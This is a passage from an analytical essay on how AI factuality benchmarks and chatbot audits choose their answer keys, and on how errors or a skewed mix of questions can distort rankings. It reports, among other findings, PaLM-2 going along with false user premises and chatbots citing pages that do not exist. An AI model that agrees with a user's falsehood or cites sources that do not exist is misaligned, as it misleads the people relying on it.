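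Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, automates most of the work for its AA-Omniscience benchmark. A program writes questions from statements in official documentation and well-known reference sources, and rewrites or discards ambiguous ones. For example, it narrowed a question about "remoteness of damage" in contract law to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A judge model grades the replies. If the answer key gives the heating value of coal coke as 24.8 million Btu per short ton, a reply of 25 is partially correct and 28 is incorrect.

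This makes it easy to add questions and keep them up to date. But Artificial Analysis must first decide which publications are authoritative, and whatever appears in them then counts as the correct answer.

| Benchmark | Where the key comes from | Best result at publication | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | The researchers' own questions | 58% truthful | September 2021 |
| FActScore | English Wikipedia | 71.5% of claims supported | May 2023 |
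| SimpleQA | Web pages found by trainers | o1-preview, F-score 44.8 | November 2024 |
| SimpleQA Verified | The same, after removing conflicts | Gemini 2.5 Pro, F-score 55.6 | September 2025 |
| AA-Omniscience | Publications judged authoritative | Claude 4.1 Opus, net score 4.8 | November 2025 |
| FACTS Parametric | Answers confirmed in Wikipedia | Gemini 3 Pro, 76.4% accuracy | December 2025 |
| FACTS, all four tests | Mixed | Gemini 3 Pro, 68.8 | December 2025 |

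Developers have since released newer models, so these results are a better guide to how hard each test was at first than to what models can do now. On AA-Omniscience, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero at launch. Grok 4 and GPT-5 were the most accurate, at 39%, but lost more points than Claude 4.1 Opus for wrong answers. The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin* reports that xAI's Grok 4.20 later set a record on the same test, with a non-hallucination rate of 78%.

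### Measuring agreement with trusted publishers

All of these benchmarks use sources as a stand-in for truth. Bashlovkina and colleagues instead measure agreement with respected sources itself. They define trusted source alignment as a model's tendency to agree with trusted publishers when a question is uncertain or controversial. They cite whether COVID-19 leaked from a lab as a question on which a model's answer is hard to evaluate directly.

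The FactCheckQA data set contains 20,871 claims reviewed by fact-checking organisations certified by the International Fact-Checking Network, which assesses its members every year on matters such as non-partisanship and openness about funding. Fact-checkers word their verdicts in many ways, so the researchers sorted them with simple rules, such as counting any verdict containing "false" or "scam" as false. This produced 1,710 true claims, 12,515 false ones, and 6,646 with more complicated verdicts, which the researchers left out of the main test.

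For each claim, the researchers told the model the date and country of the fact-check, asked whether the claim was true, and required a one-word answer. About 88% of the claims in the main test are false, so a model that always answered "no" would get 88% right. To avoid rewarding this, Bashlovkina and colleagues averaged the accuracy on true claims and the accuracy on false ones, which gives such a model only 50%. They tested three sizes of PaLM-2, a Google model of 2023:

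| Size of PaLM-2 | True claims accepted | False claims rejected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 5% | 96% | 51% |
| Small | 67% | 77% | 72% |
| Large | 83% | 77% | 80% |

The larger models did better because they accepted more of the true claims. They rejected fewer false claims than the smallest model did, mainly because the smallest model rejected nearly everything.

This finding seems to conflict with TruthfulQA, where larger models did worse, but the two tests used different models and selected their questions differently. Lin and colleagues looked for misconceptions that a model could learn by imitating people, while fact-checkers choose claims that a typical reader might wonder about. A larger model may also have been trained on more fact-checks and memorised more of them. Bashlovkina and colleagues say they are not concerned with whether a model reaches a verdict by reasoning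 or from memory, so the result can't show that larger models are better at working out what is true.

The wording of the question also mattered. The small version of PaLM-2 accepted 67% of true claims when asked neutrally, but only 56% when the user introduced them with "I saw something today that claimed". When the user stated a false claim and asked for an article about it, the model went along with the claim about 90% of the time. It explained why Munich is the capital of Germany, although it consistently named Berlin when asked directly. A low score can therefore reflect a tendency to agree with the user as well as a lack of knowledge.

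Bashlovkina and colleagues acknowledge that even trusted publishers make mistakes. Ideally, they would use a consensus of publishers instead of one organisation's certification. A model that correctly disagreed with the consensus would still lose points, which is reasonable for a test of deference, as long as nobody reports the score as accuracy.

### Giving the model the answer key

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, report what looks like strong evidence in favour of curated sources. They asked 15 models to predict how PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, had rated more than 6,000 political claims on its six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". They measured performance by macro F1, which averages the F-scores for the six ratings so that rare ratings count as much as common ones.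 A perfect score is 1. The best setup scored 0.90 with curated context, up from 0.27 without it, according to *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, a summary from Stanford, the lead author's university.

The curated context also came from PolitiFact. DeVerna and colleagues had GPT-3.5 summarise PolitiFact's articles and added PolitiFact's verdict to the end of each summary. For every claim, a program gave the model the three, six or nine summaries that seemed most relevant. Even with three, one of the summaries covered that exact claim 96% of the time, so a model could do well by finding the right summary and copying the verdict.

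The context and the answer key therefore both came from PolitiFact, so the increase from 0.27 to 0.90 mainly shows that models can look up a rating when someone supplies it. That ability is useful to a reader who wants to know what PolitiFact concluded, and DeVerna and colleagues describe their task as reproducing fact-checkers' ratings. But the experiment can't show that PolitiFact's ratings are correct, or that curated sources make a model more accurate about politics. A careless fact-checker's summaries would presumably produce a similar increase if the same fact-checker also supplied the answer key.

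Web search partly raises the same problem. OpenAI's two search models scored 0.35 and 0.50 higher than the same models without search, and about 45% of their replies linked to the exact PolitiFact article. They tended to cite left-leaning outlets with high reliability ratings from NewsGuard, a company that grades news sites. Google's search models rarely cited anything and did worse than the same models without search.

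A stronger experiment would withhold the verdict and the matching article, and take its answer key from evidence that the fact-checker did not write. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) studies a narrower question. It tests the same model on the same claims with two sets of evidence: passages that annotators had selected, and the full collection, which the program had to search for itself. One checking method was 17 to 29 points less accurate with the full collection. Much of the benefit of curated evidence may therefore come from someone having already found the relevant passage, whether or not the source is more reliable than others.

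### Errors in the keys

Haas and colleagues removed 145 questions, 12% of those they examined at that stage, because of ambiguity or conflicting sources. That percentage is not an error rate, because an answer can be correct even when some source contradicts it. Removing the questions raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score from 54.0 to 56.5, and accepting a range of numbers in the answer key raised it to 58.4. Some of the model's apparent inaccuracy was therefore probably due to faults in the test.

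Other audits have found more serious problems. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) used a program to review 1,047 answers in MedCalc, a benchmark of medical calculations, five times each. The program marked 279 of them (26.6%) as suspicious in at least four of the five reviews. Some used the wrong details from a patient's notes, and others combined the details incorrectly. Physicians checked seven of the program's findings and agreed with all of them.

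*DeepFact* (2026) describes a fact-checking program that disagreed with 90 of 200 labels in ExpertQA, an existing collection of labelled claims. Fourteen of the 90 labels were for sentences with nothing to check, such as hedges. Experts re-examined 30 of the others without seeing either verdict and agreed with the program on 28. If the remaining cases are similar, roughly 70 of the 200 labels were wrong. But the experts were allowed to use language models, so they may have shared some of the program's mistakes.

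The best-known general benchmarks have had errors too. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) cites a manual review that found mistakes in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. It also cites an audit that sorted questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic problems, into verified, revised and uncertain ones. In a test of database queries, correcting the questions and reference answers changed the ranking of the methods tested.

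Auditors can look for likely errors in a benchmark by checking where models disagree with the answer key. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) flagged questions in cybersecurity benchmarks when at least half of the models chose the same answer and the key gave a different one. A program then checked about 1,000 of these questions. It judged the key wrong in 23.8% of cases and right in 65.4%, with most of the rest uncertain. Agreement among models against the key is therefore a good reason to check it, but not enough to show that it is wrong.

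This method is good at finding mistyped answers, because models that have learned the correct answer will give a different one from the key. It will usually miss a received error, a mistake widely accepted as true. Models that have learned the error will give the same answer as the key, so nothing prompts anyone to check it.

Choosing hard questions has a similar effect. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 questions have mistyped answers, and that a model knows the truth about half of all the questions. If the benchmark keeps only the questions the model appears to miss, it will keep 485 with correct answers and all 30 with mistyped ones, so the share of wrong answers rises from 3% to nearly 6%. Received errors are more likely to be filtered out, because a model that repeats one is marked correct. SimpleQA, SimpleQA Verified and FACTS Parametric all favour questions that some models miss, so their remaining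 errors may include fewer received ones than Wikipedia as a whole, though none of the three reports a test of this.

An audit can also fail to check whether the answers are true. Annotators for *MisleadQA* (2026) approved 149 of 150 sampled items, but they checked only whether the text followed the intended design and assumed that the facts in the sources were correct.

### How a wrong key can reverse a ranking

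Suppose a test has 100 questions, and its answer key repeats a widely accepted error on five of them. Model X gives the true answer to those five, and model Y repeats the error. The key is correct on the other 95 questions, and each model gets 92 of them right.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| True answers where the key is wrong (5 questions) | 5 | 0 |
| True answers where the key is correct (95 questions) | 92 | 92 |
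| True accuracy | 97% | 92% |
| Score on the test | 92% | 97% |

X is more accurate but appears less accurate. Each of the five questions costs X a point and gives Y one, so it changes the gap between them by two points. If *e* is the share of questions on which X gives the true answer and Y repeats the key's error, then:

X's measured lead = X's true lead − 2*e*

The test will rank Y first whenever X's true lead is smaller than 2*e*. This can matter when scores are close, as on SimpleQA Verified, where OpenAI's o3 had an accuracy of 51.6% and GPT-5 50.9%, a difference of seven questions in 1,000. If the answer key contained four received errors that o3 repeated and GPT-5 corrected, GPT-5 would really be the more accurate model.

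Y's score of 97% is also higher than the 95% that a model would get if it gave the true answer to every question. An auditor with a reliable estimate of the number of errors in the answer key could therefore treat a score above that level as evidence that a model had learned some of them, even without knowing which answers were wrong.

Errors in the key can reverse the ranking of two models only if the models answer those questions differently. A mistyped answer lowers both scores by a point if both models know the truth, and a widely accepted error that both repeat raises both scores equally. Large developers' models probably share many of their errors, so the ranking may still be correct even though the scores are too high. A reversal is more likely when one model was trained on strictly filtered text and the other on a broader selection. If the filter favours the same sources as the key,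 the filtered model is more likely to resemble Y. A low score for the less filtered model could mean either that it resembles X or that it learned additional falsehoods and is less accurate than Y on the other 95 questions.

### Why curated keys are still useful

The strongest reason to use a curated key is that respected sources are right about most of the questions in these tests. Even if the 3% or so of SimpleQA questions that Wei and colleagues estimate to be faulty all contained received errors that only one of two models repeated, the gap between the models would change by only about six points. On FACTS Parametric, Gemini 3 Pro was 76.4% accurate and Claude 4.5 Opus was 30.6%. Received errors would have to affect about 23% of the questions to account for that difference, which is hard to believe. (Claude's greater willingness to abstain accounts for part of it.)

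A model that contradicts the answer key is usually wrong. In the cybersecurity audit, when at least half of the models agreed on an answer different from the key's, the key was still right almost three times as often as it was wrong. A single model that disagrees with both the key and other models is probably even less likely to be right.

Publishing a benchmark's answer key lets outsiders find and correct its errors. Haas and colleagues could improve SimpleQA because OpenAI had released the questions, answers and supporting links. Cheng and colleagues keep half of the FACTS Parametric questions private so that developers can't tailor their models to them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking that half for errors.

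How far an auditor can correct a benchmark's answers depends on the evidence available. With MedCalc, an auditor can read the patient's notes and redo the calculation. For many questions about people, dates and events, an auditor can often consult only other publications.

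## Rival audits of chatbots and who writes the answer key

Auditors who test chatbots on politics and current affairs can often check the answers only against other publications, and many auditors have political views. In 2026 two organisations with very different outlooks tested the same four chatbots: OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok. The organisations ranked the chatbots differently, which could have happened even if both answer keys were entirely correct.

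### Two audits of the same four chatbots

Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates AI models, launched a benchmark called NewsBench in May 2026. *Introducing NewsBench* describes 3,136 prompts on subjects ranging from foreign affairs and health care to everyday consumer questions. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok produced 12,542 responses, and judge models graded each one for factual accuracy, political neutrality and source quality. About 9% of ChatGPT's responses contained at least one factual error, compared with 25% of Gemini's, 41% of Claude's and 43% of Grok's.

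Just Facts, a public policy research institute, gave paid versions of the same chatbots 100 multiple-choice questions, each designed to draw out a falsehood from either the political left or right. Claude got 84 right, ChatGPT and Gemini 81 each, and Grok 80. James Agresti, the institute's president, describes the results in *Artificial Ignorance* (Issues & Insights).

Claude came third in one audit and first in the other. ChatGPT led Grok by 34 percentage points in NewsBench and by one point in the Just Facts test.

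Forum AI relies on the judgement of a bipartisan network of experts that includes former Cabinet officials, economists, journalists and national security veterans. Its chief executive, Campbell Brown, used to run news partnerships at Meta, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). The company hopes AI developers will use its experts' judgements to improve their models, so it probably has a commercial interest in those judgements becoming the standard.

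Just Facts puts more trust in official statistics and clinical trial data than in the press or the consensus of institutions. In his article, Agresti cites seven studies that found a left-leaning bias in leading models, and accuses the media of ignoring inconvenient data.

| | NewsBench | Just Facts |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Open prompts about news, policy and consumer matters | Multiple-choice questions about public policy |
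| Choice of questions | Topics that people bring to chatbots | Falsehoods from the left and the right |
| Basis for grading | Experts' judgement, applied by judge models | Just Facts' own documented answers |
| What counts as wrong | Any factual error in the response | Choosing the wrong option |
| Model versions | GPT-5.5 in one published example | ChatGPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3, Claude Opus 4.7 |
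| Safeguard | Judge models agree with the experts 86% of the time | Analysis plan fixed before testing |

Just Facts also published its questions, the chatbots' replies and the evidence for its answers, so anyone can dispute a particular verdict. When Forum AI announced its results, Anthropic asked to review the underlying data.

### One error per response

The unit of scoring is a more likely cause of ChatGPT's different results than a different version, since both auditors name GPT-5.5. One wrong date makes a whole NewsBench response count as inaccurate, so a chatbot that writes long, detailed replies has more chances to fail.

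If 2% of a chatbot's factual claims are wrong, a reply containing five claims has about a 10% chance of including an error, and a reply containing 26 claims has a 41% chance. Two chatbots with the same error rate per claim could therefore show almost the same gap as ChatGPT and Claude did. FActScore avoids this problem by scoring individual claims. Forum AI found that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were the most likely to contain buried errors, as would be expected if those answers also made more claims.

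The judge models are another possible cause. Forum AI's *We're Teaching AI to Think Like World-Class Experts* explains how the company prepares them. Staff interview experts about how they assess an answer and turn their reasoning into a list of criteria. The experts then apply the criteria to real responses, and the staff revise any that the experts interpret differently. Finally, the staff tune judge models on the experts' verdicts and reasoning until the models' verdicts largely match the experts'.

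Agreement of 86% leaves 14% of verdicts in dispute. If that figure applies to the accuracy verdicts and the disputes are spread evenly across the four chatbots, the ranking probably wouldn't change. In the most uneven case, every dispute would be over an accurate answer from Claude or Grok that was wrongly marked as inaccurate. Correcting those verdicts would lower their error rates by about 28 points each, to 13% and 15%, not far above ChatGPT's 9%. Nothing suggests that the disputes are this uneven, but Forum AI could rule it out by publishing the agreement rate for each chatbot.

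Forum AI says that its system captures the "central tendency" of expert judgement, and it refers the hardest cases to its panel and leadership. If most of the experts share a mistake, a judge model that imitates them perfectly will reproduce it. Some of the errors Forum AI found can be identified without relying much on the experts' judgement. Gemini claimed that certain health insurance premiums in Arkansas were rising by 65% to 67%, but the approved average was about 22%, a figure anyone can look up. Grok claimed that American assessments had found no effective Iranian navy or air force still operating. Forum AI counted this as an error because public reporting described Iran's forces as degraded rather than destroyed. That verdict is probably right, but it depends on trusting the reporting.

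The mix of old and new subjects also affects the score. According to Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics*, NewsBench found errors in 26% of responses to "evergreen" prompts and 44% of responses about breaking news. Just Facts asked mostly about statistics that had been available for some time, which chatbots can find more easily and auditors can check more thoroughly.

Statement also asked the four chatbots about the findings. ChatGPT's reply included the reasonable objection that NewsBench measures how closely an answer resembles good professional journalism rather than how close it is to the truth. Grok's reply attributed some of its errors to "less censored reasoning and broader retrieval". If true, this would be relevant to the dispute over filtering, but a chatbot's description of its own design is not good evidence of how it works.

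### Good sources and accurate answers

Both audits also graded the chatbots' sources. Forum AI mainly considered who had published a source. On foreign policy, 51% of ChatGPT's responses and 44% of Grok's cited at least one outlet controlled by a foreign state, such as China's Global Times. Just Facts instead checked whether each page existed and supported the answer. Of the 419 sources the chatbots supplied, 104 were pages that did not exist, and only 46% were both real and valid.

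The Just Facts method depends much less on source authority. A tester can see that a link is dead, or that a page does not answer the question, without deciding whether to trust the publisher. (Thirteen sources failed because Just Facts judged their contents false, which does require an answer key.)

In NewsBench, the grades for source quality and accuracy often did not match. Claude had the highest average score for source quality but made errors in 41% of its responses, while ChatGPT made the fewest errors despite often citing state-controlled media. In one example, Claude attributed two quotations about campaign strategy to Raul Grijalva, a congressman who had died months earlier, although NPR had attributed them to Adelita Grijalva. The chatbots differ in many other ways, so these results do not show that poor sources make a chatbot more accurate. But a chatbot can misreport a respected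 source, so an auditor should not use source quality as a substitute for checking the answers.

### Choosing the questions

Just Facts tried to word its questions so precisely that no informed person could honestly deny the answers. Many of the questions seem to meet that standard. One was whether the United States spends more per school pupil than any other nation. The answer is no, because it ranked fifth among 36 developed countries in 2020.

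The answers to other questions are debatable. Just Facts asked whether the vaccine or placebo group had the higher total death rate in the main trials of the Pfizer and Moderna COVID-19 vaccines. The rate was 13% higher in the vaccine group, but deaths were so rare that the difference was not statistically significant. The key therefore gives "About the same", and Just Facts counted Claude's answer, "Vaccine", as a falsehood from the right. Claude's answer is defensible if "higher" refers to the recorded rate, though the key's answer is better if the question is whether the vaccine affected the death rate.

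An auditor can also favour one side through the choice of questions, even if all the answers are correct. Just Facts asked what share of American households with children have a child who goes hungry because of poverty on an average day. The answer is 0.19%, according to the US Department of Agriculture, and the question targets people on the left who overstate child hunger. It would also be legitimate to ask what share experienced this at any time during a year, but the figure would be higher and the question would embarrass different people.

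The number of questions aimed at each side matters even more. The article gives each chatbot's percentage for the two groups of questions and a combined total of 74 errors. Only one split fits all of these figures: 67 questions aimed at falsehoods from the left and 33 at falsehoods from the right. If *r* is the share of questions aimed at the right, then:

overall score = *r* × score on right-wing falsehoods + (1 − *r*) × score on left-wing falsehoods

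The table shows how the overall scores would change with a different mix of questions if each chatbot kept its percentage on each kind.

| Chatbot | Left-wing falsehoods (67) | Right-wing falsehoods (33) | Actual total | Equal mix | Mix reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 54 right (81%) | 30 right (91%) | 84 | 86 | 88 |
| ChatGPT | 50 right (75%) | 31 right (94%) | 81 | 84 | 88 |
| Gemini | 51 right (76%) | 30 right (91%) | 81 | 84 | 86 |
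| Grok | 56 right (84%) | 24 right (73%) | 80 | 78 | 76 |

Reversing the mix of left-wing and right-wing falsehoods would increase ChatGPT's lead over Grok from one point to about 11, even with the same answer key. Grok would have beaten ChatGPT if fewer than 30 of the 100 questions had been about right-wing falsehoods. It would come first on a test of only left-wing falsehoods and last on a test of only right-wing ones.

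There is no strong reason to think that each side has the same number of popular falsehoods, or that users ask about them equally often, so an equal mix of questions may not be fair. An auditor could instead choose questions in proportion to how often people ask them, which would give the most weight to whatever is in the news. The two separate scores are more informative than any total because readers can apply their own weights.

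The sample is also small, at 100 questions. Each total has a margin of error of about eight points, so the order of 84, 81, 81 and 80 means very little. Just Facts acknowledges that ChatGPT was the only chatbot whose scores on the two kinds of falsehood differed by a statistically significant amount.

Just Facts also acknowledges that many of the questions came from an app it had already published online. Grok cited Just Facts once and Claude cited it three times. Some answers may therefore have been correct because the chatbot found the auditor's own material, as happened on a larger scale when DeVerna and colleagues gave models PolitiFact's verdicts.

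The two audits agree on the direction of the chatbots' political failures. In one, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude did worse on falsehoods from the left, while Grok did worse on those from the right. In NewsBench, neutrality failures leaned left 16 times as often as right for ChatGPT, 13 times for Claude and five times for Gemini, while Grok's leaned right four times as often as left. The audits measured different properties, accuracy and neutrality, so neither confirms the other's figures. But because the auditors' outlooks differ so much, their politics alone are less likely to explain the pattern they both found.

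### When one publisher supplies the key

Using fresh news can prevent chatbots from memorising the questions. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, collected articles each day for 14 days from six BBC News services, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Gemini 3 Flash turned them into 2,100 questions about details such as a figure, a quotation or a place. Six models with web search answered the same questions at the same time, choosing from five options.

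Gemini 3 Flash scored 95.6%, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4% and GPT-5 85.0%. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, scored 69.0%. Grok was ten points ahead of OpenAI's highest-scoring model, after finishing 34 points behind ChatGPT in NewsBench.

Part of the explanation may be that Suzgun and colleagues tested earlier models. Their format was also easier, because a model could recognise the right answer among the options. When they removed the options for one day's questions, average accuracy fell by 16 to 17 points, although the ranking stayed the same.

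A model's answer had to match the BBC article, though the model did not have to cite the BBC. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a case in which a Hindi article reported that Indians made up 7% of the world's merchant sailors. A model found an English-language industry site that put the share at 10% to 12%, answered 10%, and was marked wrong. The model's figure might be out of date, the BBC's might be wrong, or the two might count different groups of sailors, but the grading did not depend on which explanation was correct.

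Suzgun and colleagues acknowledge similar cases. One BBC article gave the length of the border between India and Bangladesh as 2,500 miles, while the usual figure is 4,096 kilometres. The two figures led to different answer options, and the researchers scored the question by the BBC's figure. In another case, the BBC gave a rounded figure of "about six million viewers" where a careful calculation produced 4.95 million, so a model could lose points for being more precise than the article.

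These cases probably did not distort the overall results much. Three judge models attributed 490 of the 1,497 errors to "source divergence", in which a model had found a relevant source with different details. If all 490 answers had been true and the BBC wrong, average accuracy would have risen from 88.1% to about 92%. The real effect must be much smaller, because in many of the 490 the model had found a figure for something else, such as oil imports instead of total imports.

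Access to the BBC may have affected the ranking more. The BBC restricts automated collection of its articles and has threatened legal action against AI companies that ignore the restrictions. Grok cited the BBC in 28.5% of its responses, GPT-5 in 0.2%, and Claude in none. Suzgun and colleagues suggest that Grok's figure may reflect a greater willingness to collect restricted pages rather than better search. Companies that respect a publisher's restrictions are at a disadvantage when the answer key comes from that publisher.

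The same audit shows how much accuracy depends on how a question is worded. For four days, the researchers also wrote questions containing a false detail. One asked about six survivors of an avalanche but described them with details the article had given about nine victims. All four models scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions from those days, but with the false details, Grok's accuracy fell to 70%, Gemini 3 Pro's to 55%, Claude's to 46% and GPT-5's to 19%. Detecting the false detail did not guarantee a correct answer. Claude detected it 78% of the time and Grok only 59%, but Grok still found the correct facts more often.

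### Tests built from false claims

NewsGuard, a company that grades news sites, tests chatbots with claims that it has already judged false. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims in January 2026 and found that the chatbots repeated the claims more than 28% of the time.

NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* describes three kinds of prompt. An "innocent" prompt asks neutrally about the claim, a "leading" one assumes that it is true, and a "malign" one imitates someone who wants help spreading it. Critics object that the last two provoke the falsehoods that NewsGuard then counts. NewsGuard replies that users include people with an agenda and propagandists, so a test should include prompts like theirs.

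This is a good reason to use all three prompts, but not to combine them in one score. A chatbot that writes a propagandist's article on request may have the correct information, as PaLM-2 did when it wrote about Munich as Germany's capital. The innocent prompts come closest to measuring accuracy, while the malign ones mostly measure whether a chatbot will help with deception.

A test made entirely of false claims also rewards a chatbot that rejects everything. Bashlovkina and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring true and false claims separately. NewsGuard could avoid it by adding true but surprising claims, though someone would still have to decide which claims were true.

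The results for individual chatbots are also imprecise. Each chatbot gives 30 answers, from three prompts on each of ten claims, so one answer changes its score by more than three percentage points. NewsGuard's 2025 audit found false claims in 40% of ChatGPT's responses, 17% of Gemini's and 10% of Claude's, according to Dataconomy. NewsBench later ranked the same three chatbots in the opposite order. Newer models may explain some of the change, but NewsBench also counted wrong dates and figures of every kind, while NewsGuard counted only repetitions of the chosen falsehoods.

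Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that developers had trained most chatbots in 2024 to decline many questions about news and politics, but that a year later the chatbots answered every prompt in NewsGuard's audit. Over the same period, the share of Gemini's responses containing false claims rose from 7% to 17%, while Claude's stayed the same. Fewer refusals probably contributed to Gemini's increase, since a chatbot that declines to answer cannot repeat a falsehood. But the claims tested, the models and their access to web search also changed, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of refusals. It also doesn't count the useful, accurate answers that the earlier refusals had prevented.

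Researchers also disagree about why chatbots repeat propaganda. NewsGuard points to the Pravda network, which published 3.6 million articles in 2024 promoting 207 false claims, and argues that the repetition infected AI models. *Full list of prompts and an example of a request* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) uses NewsGuard's prompts along with two Kremlin narratives, about NATO forces and American biological laboratories. The accompanying article attributes chatbots' references to Kremlin disinformation to gaps in the available information rather than manipulation. If so, publishing more reliable material on neglected subjects may help more than removing propaganda.

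These error rates don't show whether people would do better without a chatbot. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment with NewsGuard that compared chatbots with ordinary web search, which NewsGuard's earlier studies had not done. NPR concluded that the chatbots did surprisingly well. A chatbot that repeats a quarter of the false claims in a test may still be an improvement if search results repeat more of them.

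### Before and after a fact check

NewsGuard warns that repeating one of its audits weeks later will probably give different results, partly because chatbots start to cite newly published corrections. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has used this effect by asking several models about false claims just before publishing its own articles on those claims, then asking again afterwards. In five months it recorded 39 major errors by three Gemini models, ChatGPT and Grok, but it gives no error rate.

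The answers given before publication are the better evidence of accuracy, because a chatbot cannot copy an article that does not yet exist. Many of the claims concerned pictures and videos. For example, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini 2.5 Pro all classified an AI-generated picture of a damaged Ryanair window as real. A fact-checker may be able to check such claims without relying on another publisher's verdict, by tracing the original image or finding signs of editing.

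A chatbot's answers after a fact-check is published can show whether it follows the fact-checker. All the models that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture corrected their answers. After Full Fact published an article about a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II space mission, Grok and one Gemini model used it to give the right answer, but two other Gemini models still called the image real. Grok also withdrew a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then claimed he was not the mayor.

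When a chatbot corrects a claim by citing Full Fact, the correction is useful to readers if Full Fact is right. But it does not show that the chatbot examined the evidence, and the chatbot might have followed a mistaken fact check just as readily. To test whether chatbots examine evidence or defer to fact-checkers, a researcher could look at fact checks that their publishers later withdrew and see which chatbots had resisted the original verdict. The researcher would also need a comparison group of claims without a new fact check, because other publications may correct a falsehood at the same time.

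OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used a developer API rather than the ordinary ChatGPT product, and had supplied links to social media posts instead of the images or videos themselves. Google objected to the use of older Gemini models, and said its current website "consistently debunked" the same claims. OpenAI's objections are fair, as is Google's point about older models. Google's retest is weaker evidence because it took place after Full Fact had contacted the company, when many of the fact checks were probably already online.

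The charity Full Fact has since started a daily benchmark. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* covers ten weeks in which the charity put 22 questions to leading models every day. Staff graded the answers by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes giving balanced information on democratic questions. Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. Common faults included giving outdated figures and presenting rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

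Asking the same question every day can reveal errors that a single test would miss. If the answers on Sunday and Monday conflict and the facts have not changed, at least one answer is wrong. As with Regnault's thermometers, finding the error requires no answer key. The other measures depend more on Full Fact, which wrote the benchmark answers. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* explains that the charity applies the same editorial standards it uses for politicians and the media. Full Fact also published the answers, so critics can check how much a result depends on its judgement.

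### Answer keys that political opponents accept

An auditor worried about her own bias could ask people who usually disagree with one another to settle the answers. She could, for example, recruit equal numbers of ordinary people from the left and the right, so that neither side can win by outnumbering the other, then have each person rate a claim and average the ratings. The panelists do not need special authority, although they may look up the claim in sources that have it.

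Community Notes, a system on the social network X, pursues the same aim without recruiting a balanced panel. Users write notes that add context to posts, and other users rate the notes as helpful or unhelpful. Software then looks for notes that appeal to people who usually disagree. It tries to predict each rating with this formula:

predicted rating = mean + rater leniency + note helpfulness + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

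The mean is the average of all ratings. Rater leniency accounts for people who rate everything generously, and the two viewpoint numbers account for ratings that come from taking sides. Nobody has to declare a political party, because the software fits all these numbers together to past ratings. Two people who regularly like the same notes will receive similar viewpoint numbers. Only the note helpfulness term counts towards showing a note to the public.

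Suppose the mean rating is 0.4 and the 100 raters belong to two equally lenient camps, 80 with a viewpoint of +1 and 20 with a viewpoint of −1.

| | Partisan note | Broadly accepted note |
|---|---|---|
| First camp rates it helpful | 90% | 70% |
| Second camp rates it helpful | 10% | 70% |
| Average of all 100 raters | 74% | 70% |
| Average with equal camps | 50% | 70% |
| Note viewpoint | 0.4 | 0 |
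| Note helpfulness | 0.1 | 0.3 |

A simple vote would favour the partisan note because the first camp is larger. The formula puts the note's popularity at 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.9 in that camp and 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.4 = 0.1 in the other. Once the software separates out the effect of viewpoint, the broadly accepted note ranks higher, as it would with a balanced panel.

An auditor could apply the same method to a chatbot's answers or to the entries in an answer key. This would protect her from the charge that one side had written the key. But it would not correct an uneven choice of questions. Even if both camps accepted every answer in the Just Facts key, the mix of questions would still determine whether ChatGPT or Grok scored higher.

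Forum AI's *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* argues that the typical rater lacks the background to judge an answer about Iranian nuclear negotiations, or to separate verified casualty figures from provisional ones. It also warns that seeking an exactly even political split among evaluators can distract from choosing people who reason fairly. Forum AI prefers named experts because their public reputations make them harder to pressure.

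The argument about background knowledge is convincing for difficult questions. The argument about reputation is weaker when a respected source is wrong, because an expert may risk more by contradicting the accepted view than by repeating it. A balanced lay panel risks less, but may never notice the mistake.

Agreement across political camps is useful evidence because people are usually reluctant to accept facts that help their opponents. Suppose a claim that helps one camp has a 50% chance of being true. That camp would accept it 90% of the time whether it was true or false, so its acceptance isn't evidence that the claim is true. The other camp would accept it 60% of the time if it was true and 20% if it was false, so its acceptance triples the odds and raises the probability to 75%.

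The method is less useful when one camp refuses to accept an accurate but embarrassing fact. The note helpfulness term will then be low, and an auditor who requires agreement will leave the fact out of the key. This might remove many of the Just Facts questions, including the one about school spending, which contradicts a claim by President Trump, and one about government funding for college students, which contradicts claims by Senators Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders. The key would be less controversial, but it would no longer test the claims on which people most suspect chatbots of bias.

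Opposing camps can also share a mistake. American Democrats and Republicans may disagree about taxes but have learned the same false story about another country's history. They would then be just as likely to accept the story whether it was true or false, so their agreement would not be evidence that it was true.

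## Questions settled by later events, experiments or proof

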